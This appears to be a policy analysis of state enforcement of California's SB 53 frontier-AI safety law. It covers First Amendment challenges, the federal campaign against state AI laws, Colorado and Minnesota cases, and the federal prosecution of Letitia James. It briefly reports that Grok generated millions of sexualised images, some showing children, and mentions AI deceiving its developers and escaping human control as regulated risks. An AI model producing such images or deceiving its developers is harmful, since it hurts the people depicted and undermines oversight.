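SB 53's framework requirement is the most vulnerable of its main duties. The incident report and the ban on false statements are the safest.

A company challenging the framework requirement would compare it to AB 587, because in both cases the state chose the topics and the company must explain how it judges and handles them. Experts disagree sharply about how likely a model is to escape human control and what counts as an acceptable risk. The company's freedom to set its own thresholds wouldn't necessarily help the state, since X could also write its own definitions. The company could cite a second Ninth Circuit decision from 2024, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, about a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court found this requirement fell "well short" of satisfying strict scrutiny,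 according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which had filed a brief in the case.

California would reply that both of those laws concerned a company's judgement of other people's speech, while a safety framework describes how a company tests and secures its own product. Testing whether a model helps people make a nerve agent has little to do with political opinion. Several developers published such frameworks voluntarily before the law existed, which suggests that they saw some commercial value in them. Even if a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths is a far stronger interest than helping people choose a social network. The state would have more trouble showing that the law was narrowly tailored, because the company could argue that sending the framework to the state confidentially would protect the public just as well. California could answer that outsiders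 need to see a company's promises to notice when it breaks them, as the Midas Project's complaints showed.

The duty to follow the framework is easier to defend than the duty to publish it. Running a promised test is conduct, and the First Amendment doesn't usually protect a company from rules about how it makes a product. But a company could argue that the state is holding it to a promise it was forced to make. OpenAI could use that defence over the missing risk tiers, which it promised in a document written partly to show compliance with SB 53. It could hardly use the same defence over GPT-5.3-Codex, because its Preparedness Framework predates the law. The case over the risk tiers is therefore easier to prove but carries more constitutional risk.

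Parts of the transparency report look safe from a First Amendment challenge. Release dates, intended uses and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement are ordinary product information, and companies already publish system cards to inform customers. The summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is closer to opinion. A company could argue that "low risk" is a contested judgement, and the state could reply that it asks only for the results of work the company has already done.

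The incident report is an account of what happened. Governments have long required airlines to report accidents and drug companies to report harmful side effects, and few people would call those reports controversial speech. SB 53's report is required only after a serious event and goes confidentially to an agency, so the duty is narrower than a duty to publish. Confidentiality isn't a complete defence, because the First Amendment also covers speech that the government compels in private. A developer might also object to having to decide whether its model had "deceived" it. That is a hard technical question, but answering it doesn't reveal a political view.

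The regular summaries of risk from internal use also go confidentially to the agency, but they have a different weakness. They concern models that the company may not be selling, so California would struggle to argue that they are commercial speech. It would have to defend them as routine reports to a regulator or as a narrow response to a grave danger.

SB 53's ban on false statements doesn't compel anyone to speak, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. The ban is still open to some challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a false statement doesn't lose protection merely because it is false. The state could easily defend applying the ban to a safety claim in a sales document. It would have more trouble with a chief executive's prediction in a magazine essay that AI will not escape human control, because the prediction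 is an opinion about the future and the essay may not be commercial speech. The law's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this risk.

The RAISE Act's duties are similar enough for the same arguments to apply. New York would have a better local precedent, because Cronan accepted disclosures that the Ninth Circuit had rejected.

A court that rejected one duty wouldn't necessarily reject the rest. Most of AB 587's other requirements survived, and California courts normally keep the valid parts of a law that has a severability clause. But SB 53's duties depend on one another. If companies no longer had to publish frameworks, a developer without one would have nothing to follow and could not misstate its compliance. The state's remaining power would apply mostly to companies that made voluntary commitments.

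### Choosing a first case

A defendant in the first SB 53 case would have a strong reason to raise the First Amendment, because winning on that point could invalidate the law as well as defeat the penalty. It is also easier to challenge a whole statute on free-speech grounds than on most others. The challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, whereas most other challenges require proof that no valid application exists.

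A loss would also give companies an argument against the similar laws in New York and Illinois, which makes a case as ambiguous as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex particularly unattractive to bring.

The First Amendment risk should affect whether an attorney general brings an SB 53 case and which one. A developer that concealed a serious incident would make a better first defendant than one that left a risk tier out of a system card, even if the omission were easier to prove. The state could defend the requirement to report incidents as a narrow demand for facts, and the judge would see what the company had hidden.

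A claim of consumer deception avoids much of the First Amendment problem, because the company chose to make the statement and the state objects only that it was misleading. The California Supreme Court held in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) that Nike's public statements about working conditions at its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, even though they addressed a public controversy, because the company made them to promote its products. A private plaintiff could therefore sue over them under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and the parties settled. A developer's public promises about safety testing resemble Nike's statements about working conditions.

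Suing under the older consumer law doesn't fully avoid the constitutional question. If a company's promise appears only in a document that SB 53 required, the company can deny that it was promoting anything. If the attorney general calls a practice "unlawful" because it violates SB 53, the company can challenge SB 53 in its defence. The safest consumer claim relies on what the company said in advertisements, interviews or voluntary publications. Bonta's office relied on public nuisance and deception in its November lawsuit against OpenAI.

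Constitutional risk explains the lack of an SB 53 lawsuit better than the lack of any visible inquiry, since a letter to OpenAI would not have put the law before a judge. While the xAI appeal is pending, it would be sensible to wait a few months to learn which test the Ninth Circuit applies before bringing any case that depends on SB 53's disclosure duties.

### Companies can sue first

An attorney general can't protect a transparency law from lawsuits by not enforcing it. X sued over AB 587 without waiting for the state to accuse it of a violation, and xAI sued over AB 2013 before the law had taken effect. The federal government can also challenge state AI laws on other grounds.

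An attorney general who waits to sue can also lose the choice of court. If California sued a developer for SB 53 penalties, it would file in state court, where the case would normally stay because the claim arises under state law. California's courts must follow the US Supreme Court on the First Amendment, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the X case doesn't bind them. Federal judges also usually decline to interfere with a state enforcement case already under way. A company that sues first can go to federal court, where trial judges in California must follow the X ruling. It can also seek its legal fees if it wins, which would be harder for a company that only defended itself against a penalty. An attorney general who expects a challenge anyway may do better to file a strong case early.

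So far, Musk's companies have brought all three of the transparency suits described here. Other developers have less reason to challenge SB 53 because suing over a safety law would attract bad publicity, particularly after the Hugging Face attack. A developer is more likely to make a First Amendment argument once the state threatens it with a penalty or a demand for something it badly wants to keep private.

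To challenge a law before it is enforced, a company must show a credible threat that the state will enforce it against the company. *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reports that the court in xAI's case ordered the state to respond about enforcement, and that xAI complained the response didn't properly say whether the state planned any action. Courts generally presume that a state intends to enforce a new law unless the state says it won't. A formal promise not to enforce SB 53 might therefore get a challenge dismissed, but every developer would then know it could ignore the law.

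## Colorado's AI law and the federal campaign against state rules

An attorney general who enforces an AI law may have to fight the federal government as well as the company. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, withhold money from states that keep them, and look for ways to override them. Nine months later the agencies had done only part of this. The campaign's clearest result came in Colorado, where the attorney general agreed not to enforce an AI law that hadn't yet taken effect and that many of the state's leaders wanted to change.

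### What the December 2025 order can do

Trump's order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of fifty state ones. He can't create that standard alone. The order gives federal agencies a series of tasks but doesn't repeal or invalidate any state law, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). Only Congress, a court, or an agency using power that Congress gave it can displace a state law.

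| Part of the order | Due | What agencies delivered | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January | Can sue or support a suit, but only a court can block a law |
| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March | Nothing by late June | None by itself |
| Conditions on leftover broadband grants | 11 March | No AI condition by the end of September | Binding only if Congress allowed it |
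| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | 11 March | Proposal on 1 July, not final by mid-September | Guidance that doesn't bind courts |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list in June | Binding if the commission has the authority |
| Recommendation to Congress | No deadline | Issued in March | None until Congress acts |

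In a June review for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline (WLF 2026).

The Commerce Department's delay held up other agencies, because its list of state laws would determine which states would lose broadband money and when the FCC had to act. Trump had asked the department to identify, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could fit the second description.

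The FTC had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices displaces state laws on AI outputs. The theory is that a law against biased results could force a model to give a less accurate answer, which would deceive the user. According to the FTC (2026), a law such as Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". This does little more than restate the ordinary rule that federal law prevails over conflicting state law. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), Kevin Moriarty argued that the commission had made no real case for preemption and had instead set out an aggressive theory for regulating AI models itself. The commission approved the nine-page proposal 2–0, and it was still a proposal in mid-September, according to Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026).

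SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require companies to change a model's answers, so even a final statement along these lines would barely affect either law.

### Whether Trump targeted the frontier AI laws

The order names only Colorado's law. An earlier draft also named California's, but the White House removed that reference before Trump signed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026).

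S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reported that two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 19 February 2026 to include New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's act in his evaluation. In their letter, released by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, they conceded that laws of general applicability already protect consumers from many AI risks. California's Unfair Competition Law is a law of this kind.

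In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, an April 2026 report for the Institute for Family Studies, Jared Hayden wrote that the administration was defending its plans by pointing to "woke" laws such as Colorado's and the RAISE Act. The label fits Colorado's law better, since the RAISE Act has no rules on discrimination.

The White House showed its hostility to frontier safety laws most clearly in Utah, a Republican state. In February it sent a one-page memo against a Utah bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, assess risks, report certain incidents and protect whistleblowers. The White House was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026). The memo gave no legal reason. California's SB 53 imposes almost the same duties,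 so the White House would presumably oppose it too. By July only California, New York and Illinois had frontier AI laws, so Utah had not passed its bill.

### The broadband money

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend fast internet service. After approving every state's construction plan, the administration expected about $21 billion to remain, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Trump's order threatens this remaining money, not the construction grants. On 30 September a bipartisan group of senators was still pressing the administration to explain how states could use the remaining money, according to Keith (2026), *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

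California's original share of the program was about $1.86 billion. Its award is $1.42 billion, according to Keith (2026), *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*. If the award covers all the state's planned construction, roughly $440 million would remain at risk. New York could lose less than its full share of about $665 million, because part of that pays for construction.

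Even the California estimate is 200 times the $2.2 million that the state budgeted for its SB 53 staff. But the broadband penalty would apply to any state with an onerous AI law, whether or not anyone enforced it, so Bonta couldn't save the money by declining to enforce SB 53. The legislature would have to repeal the law.

Trump's order also told every federal agency to consider whether it could limit discretionary grants to states that had no such law or that made a binding agreement not to enforce theirs during the grant period. A state agency that wanted a research or transport grant would then have a reason to lobby the attorney general not to enforce the law. Because voters elect the attorney general in California and New York, the governor probably couldn't make such an agreement alone. Accounts of the order's progress in June and September described no such agreement.

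The conditions are legally weak. Brian McGrail, a Commerce Department adviser under President Biden, noted that the broadband statute concerns building networks and never mentions AI. He also expected courts to apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide issues of vast economic and political importance. Trump himself limited the broadband penalty to what federal law allows. But a state would have trouble suing before the administration lists its law, because it would not yet have lost anything. The Commerce Department's delay has therefore postponed both the penalty and a court test.

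California has already faced a similar choice over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. In November 2025 the administration added a grant term, Condition 50, that limits how states enforce such rules against companies receiving BEAD money. Consumer groups urged Newsom to refuse the grant. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson 2026) reports that the state instead accepted the $1.4 billion and announced that it stood by its law. The state's reservations did not sway federal officials, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Broadband Breakfast). State officials evidently preferred a possible lawsuit later to giving up either the money or the law now. They might make the same choice over SB 53, although an attorney general who then enforced the law would risk starting the dispute.

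### How Colorado's law stalled

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies that built or used them had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system unlawfully treats or affects people differently because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, as with SB 53's penalties.

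Colorado officials were seeking changes to the law long before Trump's order. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. A month later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor publicly promised changes. Legislators failed to agree on them in the spring of 2025, and in a special session that August they postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Roll Call reported in February 2026 that a working group was also involved.

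Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026. On 24 April the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, arguing mainly that the law denied people equal protection because it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Weiser agreed the same day to pause enforcement. *AI State Legislation* (2026), an anonymous online tracker, reports that a magistrate judge barred him on 27 April from opening investigations or bringing cases under the law, and that he promised to make no rules until the legislative session ended.

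In his commentary for WLF, Jung counted this as the task force's first legal victory. The judge's order came only 18 days after xAI's complaint. But the order followed an agreement, so it doesn't establish that the law was unconstitutional. Weiser also gave up little, because he couldn't have enforced the law for another nine weeks and his staff would have been defending a text that the legislature might soon discard.

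According to Moriarty, Colorado had repealed the law by July and replaced it with one that judges AI systems by existing federal and state civil rights laws. The FTC published its proposal that month. Sequeira (2026), *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that the regulations the federal attack focused on had already been repealed. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) described the proposal as an attack on the revised law too.

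Federal pressure explains the pause well but the repeal less well. Colorado's leaders had wanted for two years to rewrite the law, and the June start date would have forced them to decide in the spring of 2026 even without the lawsuit. The lawsuit may have strengthened those who wanted a full replacement instead of amendments, but showing that would take evidence from the negotiations, such as drafts from before and after 9 April.

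Weiser's record also makes it unlikely that he agreed to wait because of fear. He had threatened to sue over the order while it was still a draft, and in December 2025 he led 22 states and the District of Columbia in telling the FCC that it had no power to override state AI laws. He had also been running for governor since January 2025, and as a Democrat facing a primary he had good political reasons to fight the Trump administration. His agreement to wait therefore suggests that he didn't think this law was worth defending in its existing form.

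Unlike Colorado's law, SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Newsom, who signed it, now wants to strengthen it. If Bonta agreed to pause enforcement, he would give up a power he already has over every large frontier developer in the state. The RAISE Act is closer to Colorado's law, because James can't bring a case under it until 1 January 2027 and could agree to a short delay without giving up much.

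### Minnesota's law on AI-made nude images

Minnesota's legislature voted almost unanimously in 2026 to ban AI "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude or sexual images of real people. Governor Tim Walz signed the ban in May, and xAI sued on 29 July. A judge refused the company's request to block the ban, NBC News reported, and it took effect on 1 August.

That month, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government argue a point without joining the case. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported the department's main arguments. It objected that Minnesota's definition of an intimate body part is broader than the federal one and would cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned that excessive state measures could harm national security, and it cited the December 2025 order.

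Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the court the next day to dismiss xAI's suit, citing the record of the company's AI model, Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 showing children.

Ellison defended a popular law against a harm with identifiable victims, and it had strong support from both parties. Weiser's law was unpopular and required companies to manage a statistical risk. The Justice Department opposed both laws, so differences in federal pressure can't fully explain why Ellison fought and Weiser paused. SB 53 falls between the two laws because it addresses a future risk, but the Hugging Face attack has given the public a concrete example.

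Federal lawyers opposed a state law against images that sometimes show children, despite the order's exemption for child-safety laws, which covers only proposed legislation.

### Would a federal suit against SB 53 succeed?

In Colorado and Minnesota, the Justice Department supported a case that xAI had already begun. According to Mondaq, the task force had filed no lawsuits by early March. Later accounts of the department's AI work, including one from November, mention no federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but only a search of court dockets could rule one out.

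The order suggests two main grounds for such a suit but, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, also lets the department use any other legal theory.

One ground comes from the commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have inferred from it that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade in a way that clearly outweighs the local benefit, a limit known as the dormant commerce clause. Trump complained in the order that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. SB 53 does influence models that people use everywhere, since developers usually release the same model nationwide.

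The US Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The court upheld the ban and refused to strike down state laws merely because they have practical effects elsewhere. A challenge to SB 53 would be harder to win, because the law treats local and outside developers alike and most of the companies it covers are in California. The burden is also mainly paperwork. A developer can meet both California's 15-day deadline for incident reports and New York's 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours.

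The other ground is preemption, which requires a federal law or valid regulation that conflicts with the state law or displaces it. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety. The order's greatest potential threat to state laws is therefore the FCC proceeding, because a federal standard for reporting and disclosure would cover much the same ground as SB 53's transparency reports. But the commission's power comes from laws on telephone, broadcast and internet networks. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the commission couldn't impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality laws after giving up its own authority over the subject. The 22 states that wrote to the FCC about AI also argued that the commission had exceeded its authority.

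The Justice Department would also have difficulty suing alone. The provisions of SB 53 most open to challenge raise First Amendment questions, but the speech rights belong to the developers, and the federal government can't easily assert them. Jung wrote more broadly that the department relied on a private plaintiff in Colorado and would face greater challenges in cases it brought by itself. To avoid this difficulty, it would need a frontier developer willing to attack a safety law in public.

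xAI might be willing. The company sued three days before California's training-data law took effect and three days before Minnesota's ban did. If it treated the RAISE Act the same way, it would file at the end of December 2026.

A weak federal suit could still stop enforcement for a long time. The Justice Department sued to block California's net neutrality law on 30 September 2018, the day the state enacted it. Becerra, then California's attorney general, agreed not to enforce the law while the *Mozilla* case continued. The department dropped its suit in February 2021, after President Biden took office, and the Ninth Circuit later ruled against the internet companies that had also sued. The law went unenforced for more than two years after it was due to take effect.

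California had less to lose by waiting in that case, because a state can later correct the harm done by an internet provider that slows some websites. If a frontier developer skips safety tests during a two-year pause, the state can't undo a catastrophe that follows.

### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress could do what Trump's order can't. Its members have tried several approaches since 2025:

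| Proposal | Main sponsors | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ted Cruz (R) | Ten-year block on enforcing state AI regulation |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, draft of March 2026 | Marsha Blackburn (R) | Overrides state laws that conflict with it |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2026 | Todd Young (R) and Maria Cantwell (D) | No direct override; puts a federal centre in charge of voluntary standards |
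| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Three-year block on state rules aimed at developing AI models |

The Senate removed Cruz's moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Supporters then failed to attach it to a defence bill, and Trump turned to the executive order. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own framework and asked for a law to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Jung saw this as a sign that the administration had shifted its hopes from the courts to Congress.

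Obernolte and Trahan's draft poses the most direct threat to SB 53. It would not displace general laws or state rules on how companies distribute, sell or use AI. A company would argue that the state could no longer enforce SB 53's requirements for safety frameworks and summaries of risks from internal use, because they concern model development. California would have a better argument for keeping the transparency report, which a developer must publish when it releases a model. Bonta could still sue under the Unfair Competition Law or for public nuisance, although a company might argue that he was using a general law to enforce a displaced one.

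An attorney general who expected this draft to pass would have good reason to build cases on general consumer law.

A group of House members working on AI policy quickly objected to the draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of the group's leaders, Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, denounced any attempt to preempt the states. Anthropic wanted courts to interpret any preemption narrowly and to resolve ambiguity in the states' favour. At the end of September, states were still urging Congress not to preempt them.

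Democrats won a new congressional majority in the November 2026 elections. The law firm Wiley Rein expected this to bring oversight hearings and investigations of the FCC but little change in its agenda, according to Broadband Breakfast. The result makes a sweeping moratorium less likely from January 2027, but a compromise remains possible because Trahan and Cantwell are Democrats. Supporters of a broader override also have a reason to act before the new members take their seats.

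### The Super Intelligence Task Force

On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, created by a memorandum of 13 October. The task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil work on advanced AI and deal with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. It also took over the work of the AI Litigation Task Force, according to the National Law Review (2026).

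The earlier unit existed only to challenge state AI laws. That work is now part of one item on a list of six, alongside setting priorities for prosecutors and resolving conflicts between investigations. The memorandum focuses mainly on misuse by foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters, but it keeps the civil lawsuits and the aim of promoting innovation "without burdensome regulation".

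The reorganisation could reduce pressure on the states by giving the same officials more urgent work. It could also help state attorneys general, since federal investigators might now take an interest in the same incidents. But the new unit's leaders can ask federal prosecutors to notify them before opening or settling AI investigations. If the department were investigating a developer while arguing that a state should not regulate it, the company could cite the federal inquiry as a reason for the state to wait.

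### Has the pressure discouraged enforcement?

Six months after the order, states were increasingly passing AI laws, the Associated Press reported in Levy (2026), *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. The new bills were narrower than earlier ones, but governors had already vetoed or otherwise blocked the broader versions. Illinois adopted its frontier AI law in July 2026.

California also used an exception in Trump's December 2025 order, which tells his advisers not to propose overriding state rules on what governments buy. On 30 March Newsom ordered state agencies to draft AI safety requirements for companies that do business with them, according to Cooley's *State AI Laws Where Are They Now* (2026).

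The pressure probably has more effect in Republican states. Roll Call reported that lawmakers aligned with the administration were more likely to take its threats seriously, though not all of them gave way. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who sponsored Utah's bill, said publicly that the order went too far, while Florida's House deferred to Trump. This deterrence reduces the number of states with a frontier AI law to enforce, but it gives little indication of how Bonta or James will use their states' laws.

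Attorneys general have protested repeatedly. In late September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 asked congressional leaders to create federal oversight of AI without preempting state laws, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). They wanted mandatory safety testing, uniform incident reports with public findings, and safety bodies independent of commercial interests. They also called for international coordination to manage the pace of AI progress and prevent uncontrollable superintelligence. They argued that state officials should be able to enforce both federal and state protections.

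The 36 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in November 2025 stressed scams and harm to children. Fewer signed in September, but they asked for much more and focused on the risks that SB 53 addresses. The Hugging Face attack, disclosed in July, is a more likely cause of this shift than the executive order, which was nine months old by September.

Signing a letter takes an attorney general little effort or risk, so these letters are better evidence of opposition to preemption than of willingness to sue a developer. No public evidence shows that Bonta dropped or delayed an SB 53 matter because of federal pressure. His office was silent about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, when the Commerce Department hadn't listed any law and the task force hadn't filed anything. A lack of staff and an ambiguous complaint explain that silence better than federal pressure does.

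Federal pressure might instead influence which law an attorney general chooses. Bonta's November suit against OpenAI used general laws, as an office trying to avoid a fight with the Justice Department would. But those laws also have other advantages over SB 53. If a suit added a modest SB 53 claim to claims under the older laws, that would be good evidence that the office was not trying to avoid that fight, because the SB 53 claim would bring in little money and give federal lawyers a state AI law to attack.

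All these measures put pressure on a state or its laws. The Justice Department can also act against an attorney general personally, as it did when it prosecuted James in 2025.

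## The federal prosecution of Letitia James

In October 2025 a federal grand jury in Virginia indicted Letitia James, New York's attorney general, on two charges over a home loan. A judge dismissed the charges 46 days later, and two more grand juries declined to bring new ones. The Justice Department has asked an appeals court to revive the case, and news coverage through November 2026 reported no decision. The case did not involve artificial intelligence, but only James can sue for the RAISE Act's main penalties, so her response to the prosecution bears on whether personal pressure from Washington changes what an attorney general enforces.

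### How the case began

After Trump's first term, James sued him and his family business for fraud and won. In April 2025 the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, a Trump appointee, referred her to the Justice Department for possible prosecution over her mortgage documents. The FBI opened an investigation the next month.

Erik Siebert, the interim US attorney for the Eastern District of Virginia, was responsible for deciding whether to charge James. A US attorney runs the federal prosecutors' office in one district and reports to the US attorney general. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) reported that Siebert had told senior officials he doubted that charges against James and the former FBI director James Comey were viable. On 19 September Trump told reporters he wanted Siebert out, and Siebert resigned hours later.

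That weekend Trump addressed a social media post to Pam Bondi, then the US attorney general, demanding action against Comey, James and Senator Adam Schiff. "They're all guilty as hell, but nothing is going to be done," he wrote, as quoted by NY Carib News. He also praised Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide who had once been his personal lawyer. Bondi named Halligan interim US attorney on 22 September. Halligan had never worked as a prosecutor. Seventeen days later she presented the case against James to the grand jury alone.

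### The charges and the defence

The two counts were bank fraud and making false statements to a financial institution. Prosecutors alleged that James got better loan terms on a house in Norfolk, Virginia, by calling it a second home when she had rented it to a family of three. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. James*, they said this violated a "Second Home Rider" attached to the loan. James pleaded not guilty on 24 October, and the court set a trial for 26 January 2026.

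James made two main arguments for dismissal. *Attorney General Letitia A. James' Motion and Memorandum* (2025) argued that Bondi had no power to appoint Halligan, so Halligan had no authority to bring charges. A second motion accused the government of vindictive prosecution, which means charging someone to punish them for exercising a legal right, and selective prosecution, which means singling someone out for an improper reason. Fifty-eight former state attorneys general from both parties asked to file a brief supporting that motion.

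The Justice Department refused to hand over documents about its motives, saying that James first had to produce objective evidence of misconduct. It argued that without evidence of bias, judges could not examine a prosecutor's charging decisions.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a borrower might break the terms of a loan and officials might look for the breach only because the president disliked her. Trump's post and Siebert's doubts are unusually direct evidence of that motive. A grand jury did find probable cause for the charges, which supports the department's account. No court has decided the retaliation claim, because the appointment problem ended the case first.

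### The dismissal

Federal law lets the US attorney general fill a vacant US attorney's post for 120 days. After that, the district's judges choose who serves until the Senate confirms someone. Siebert's 120 days had ended by late May 2025.

On 24 November, in *Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2025), Judge Cameron McGowan Currie ruled that Bondi had appointed Halligan unlawfully. The indictment might have survived if a lawfully appointed prosecutor had taken part, but Halligan alone had presented the case and signed the indictment. Bondi had tried to fix this on 31 October by giving Halligan the extra title of "Special Attorney", backdated to 22 September (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Currie held that this came too late. She dismissed the case without prejudice, which left the government free to seek new charges.

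A grand jury in Norfolk declined to indict James on 4 December, and one in Alexandria declined a week later. Grand juries hear only the prosecution's side and rarely refuse to indict. They don't give reasons, so the jurors may have found the evidence weak, or they may have thought the case was political. Either way, the two refusals suggest that the Justice Department would struggle to persuade a trial jury, which must be unanimous and convinced beyond reasonable doubt.

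### The appeal

The department appealed on 19 December 2025. According to Law&Crime's *DOJ refuses to take 'strong medicine'*, the department's lawyers called the appointment error a "paperwork mistake" that had not harmed James or Comey, whose indictment Currie had dismissed for the same reason. They argued that Halligan needed only to be an "attorney for the government" to obtain an indictment, and that Bondi could have given her that status under another law. In a later brief, according to Law&Crime's *Pam Bondi's time travel meant she 'obtained and signed' Comey, James indictments*, they also claimed that Bondi had in effect obtained the indictments herself by ratifying Halligan's work.

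James and Comey replied that the Justice Department's reading of the law would let a president keep loyal interim prosecutors in place indefinitely and avoid the Senate, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases* (2026). The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, heard the case on 15 September 2026. *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* (Foretek, 2026) reported that two of the three judges seemed to agree that the improper appointment had doomed both cases.

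A ruling for James wouldn't prevent another prosecution. Prosecutors generally have ten years to charge bank fraud, so they could try again over a 2020 loan until 2030. The Justice Department has already started over against another of Trump's opponents, filing a new criminal case against Comey shortly before the November 2026 elections, according to Tucker and Durkin Richer in *Trump's Justice Department faces a new era of scrutiny*. They also report that grand juries or judges had rejected many of the department's investigations of Trump's perceived adversaries and that others had stalled. US attorney general Todd Blanche said after the elections that the department would not back down.

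### Investigations of her official work

The mortgage case concerned James's private affairs. A separate investigation is more relevant to AI enforcement because it targeted decisions she had made as attorney general.

In the summer of 2025 John Sarcone, then acting US attorney for the Northern District of New York, sent James's office grand jury subpoenas for information about her fraud case against Trump and her case against the National Rifle Association. In January 2026 a federal judge quashed the subpoenas because Sarcone, too, was serving unlawfully. An appeals court agreed in August, according to CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed* (2026). Hausmann (2026), in *Acting U.S. attorney was serving illegally when he subpoenaed Letitia James*, concluded that Sarcone's investigations could not move forward.

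These rulings depended on who had signed the subpoenas. They don't bar a lawfully appointed prosecutor from using a grand jury to examine why a state sued someone. If James sued an AI developer the president supported, a properly appointed US attorney could still demand her office's files on the case.

Federal lawyers may also be pursuing a newer complaint. In late August 2026 a lawyer in James's office claimed in an email to colleagues that his boss had told him "to find and pursue crimes" by Trump's allies. Federal criminal and civil lawyers then met with him for several hours, according to unnamed sources in a New York Post story by Fitz-Gibbon (2026), *Fed investigators met with Tish James whistleblower*. The office called it a personnel matter and strongly denied that it enforced the law according to people's politics. The lawyer's claim is unproven, and the story did not report how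 seriously the federal lawyers took it.

### How the pressure could reach AI cases

A prosecution like this could affect AI enforcement in several ways even though it concerned a house.

The most personal deterrent is the cost of a legal defence. Within five weeks of her indictment, six defence lawyers had appeared for James or asked to. A web search found no figure for their fees. An attorney general who expects such bills might avoid cases that anger the White House. But Trump's hostility to James dates from her fraud suit, years before the RAISE Act, so another case he disliked would probably add little to the danger she already faces. The deterrent should be stronger for an attorney general whom the Justice Department has not yet targeted, such as a newly elected one deciding on a first AI case.

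The demand on James's time is a weaker concern. The criminal docket reached 140 entries in under seven weeks, but her defence lawyers did most of that work, and she didn't attend the main hearing on Halligan's appointment. Subpoenas to the office are more disruptive, because staff have to find and review the records. A federal demand for old files could take up weeks of work in the division that handles large consumer cases.

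James might also have become more cautious about starting new fights with Washington. Her public actions give no sign of it:

| Date | Action by James's office | Target | Her legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Suing with other states to keep Musk's Department of Government Efficiency out of Treasury data | Federal government | No known investigation |
| August 2025 | Sued the operator of the payment network Zelle over fraud | Technology company | Under FBI investigation |
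| August 2025 | Signed the 44-state letter on chatbots and children | AI companies | Under FBI investigation |
| December 2025 | Signed the second, more specific letter on chatbots | AI companies | Between the two grand jury refusals |
| January 2026 | Investigating whether Instacart charged shoppers different prices for the same product | Technology company | Government's appeal pending |
| June 2026 | Leading the multistate investigation of ChatGPT | OpenAI | Appeal pending |
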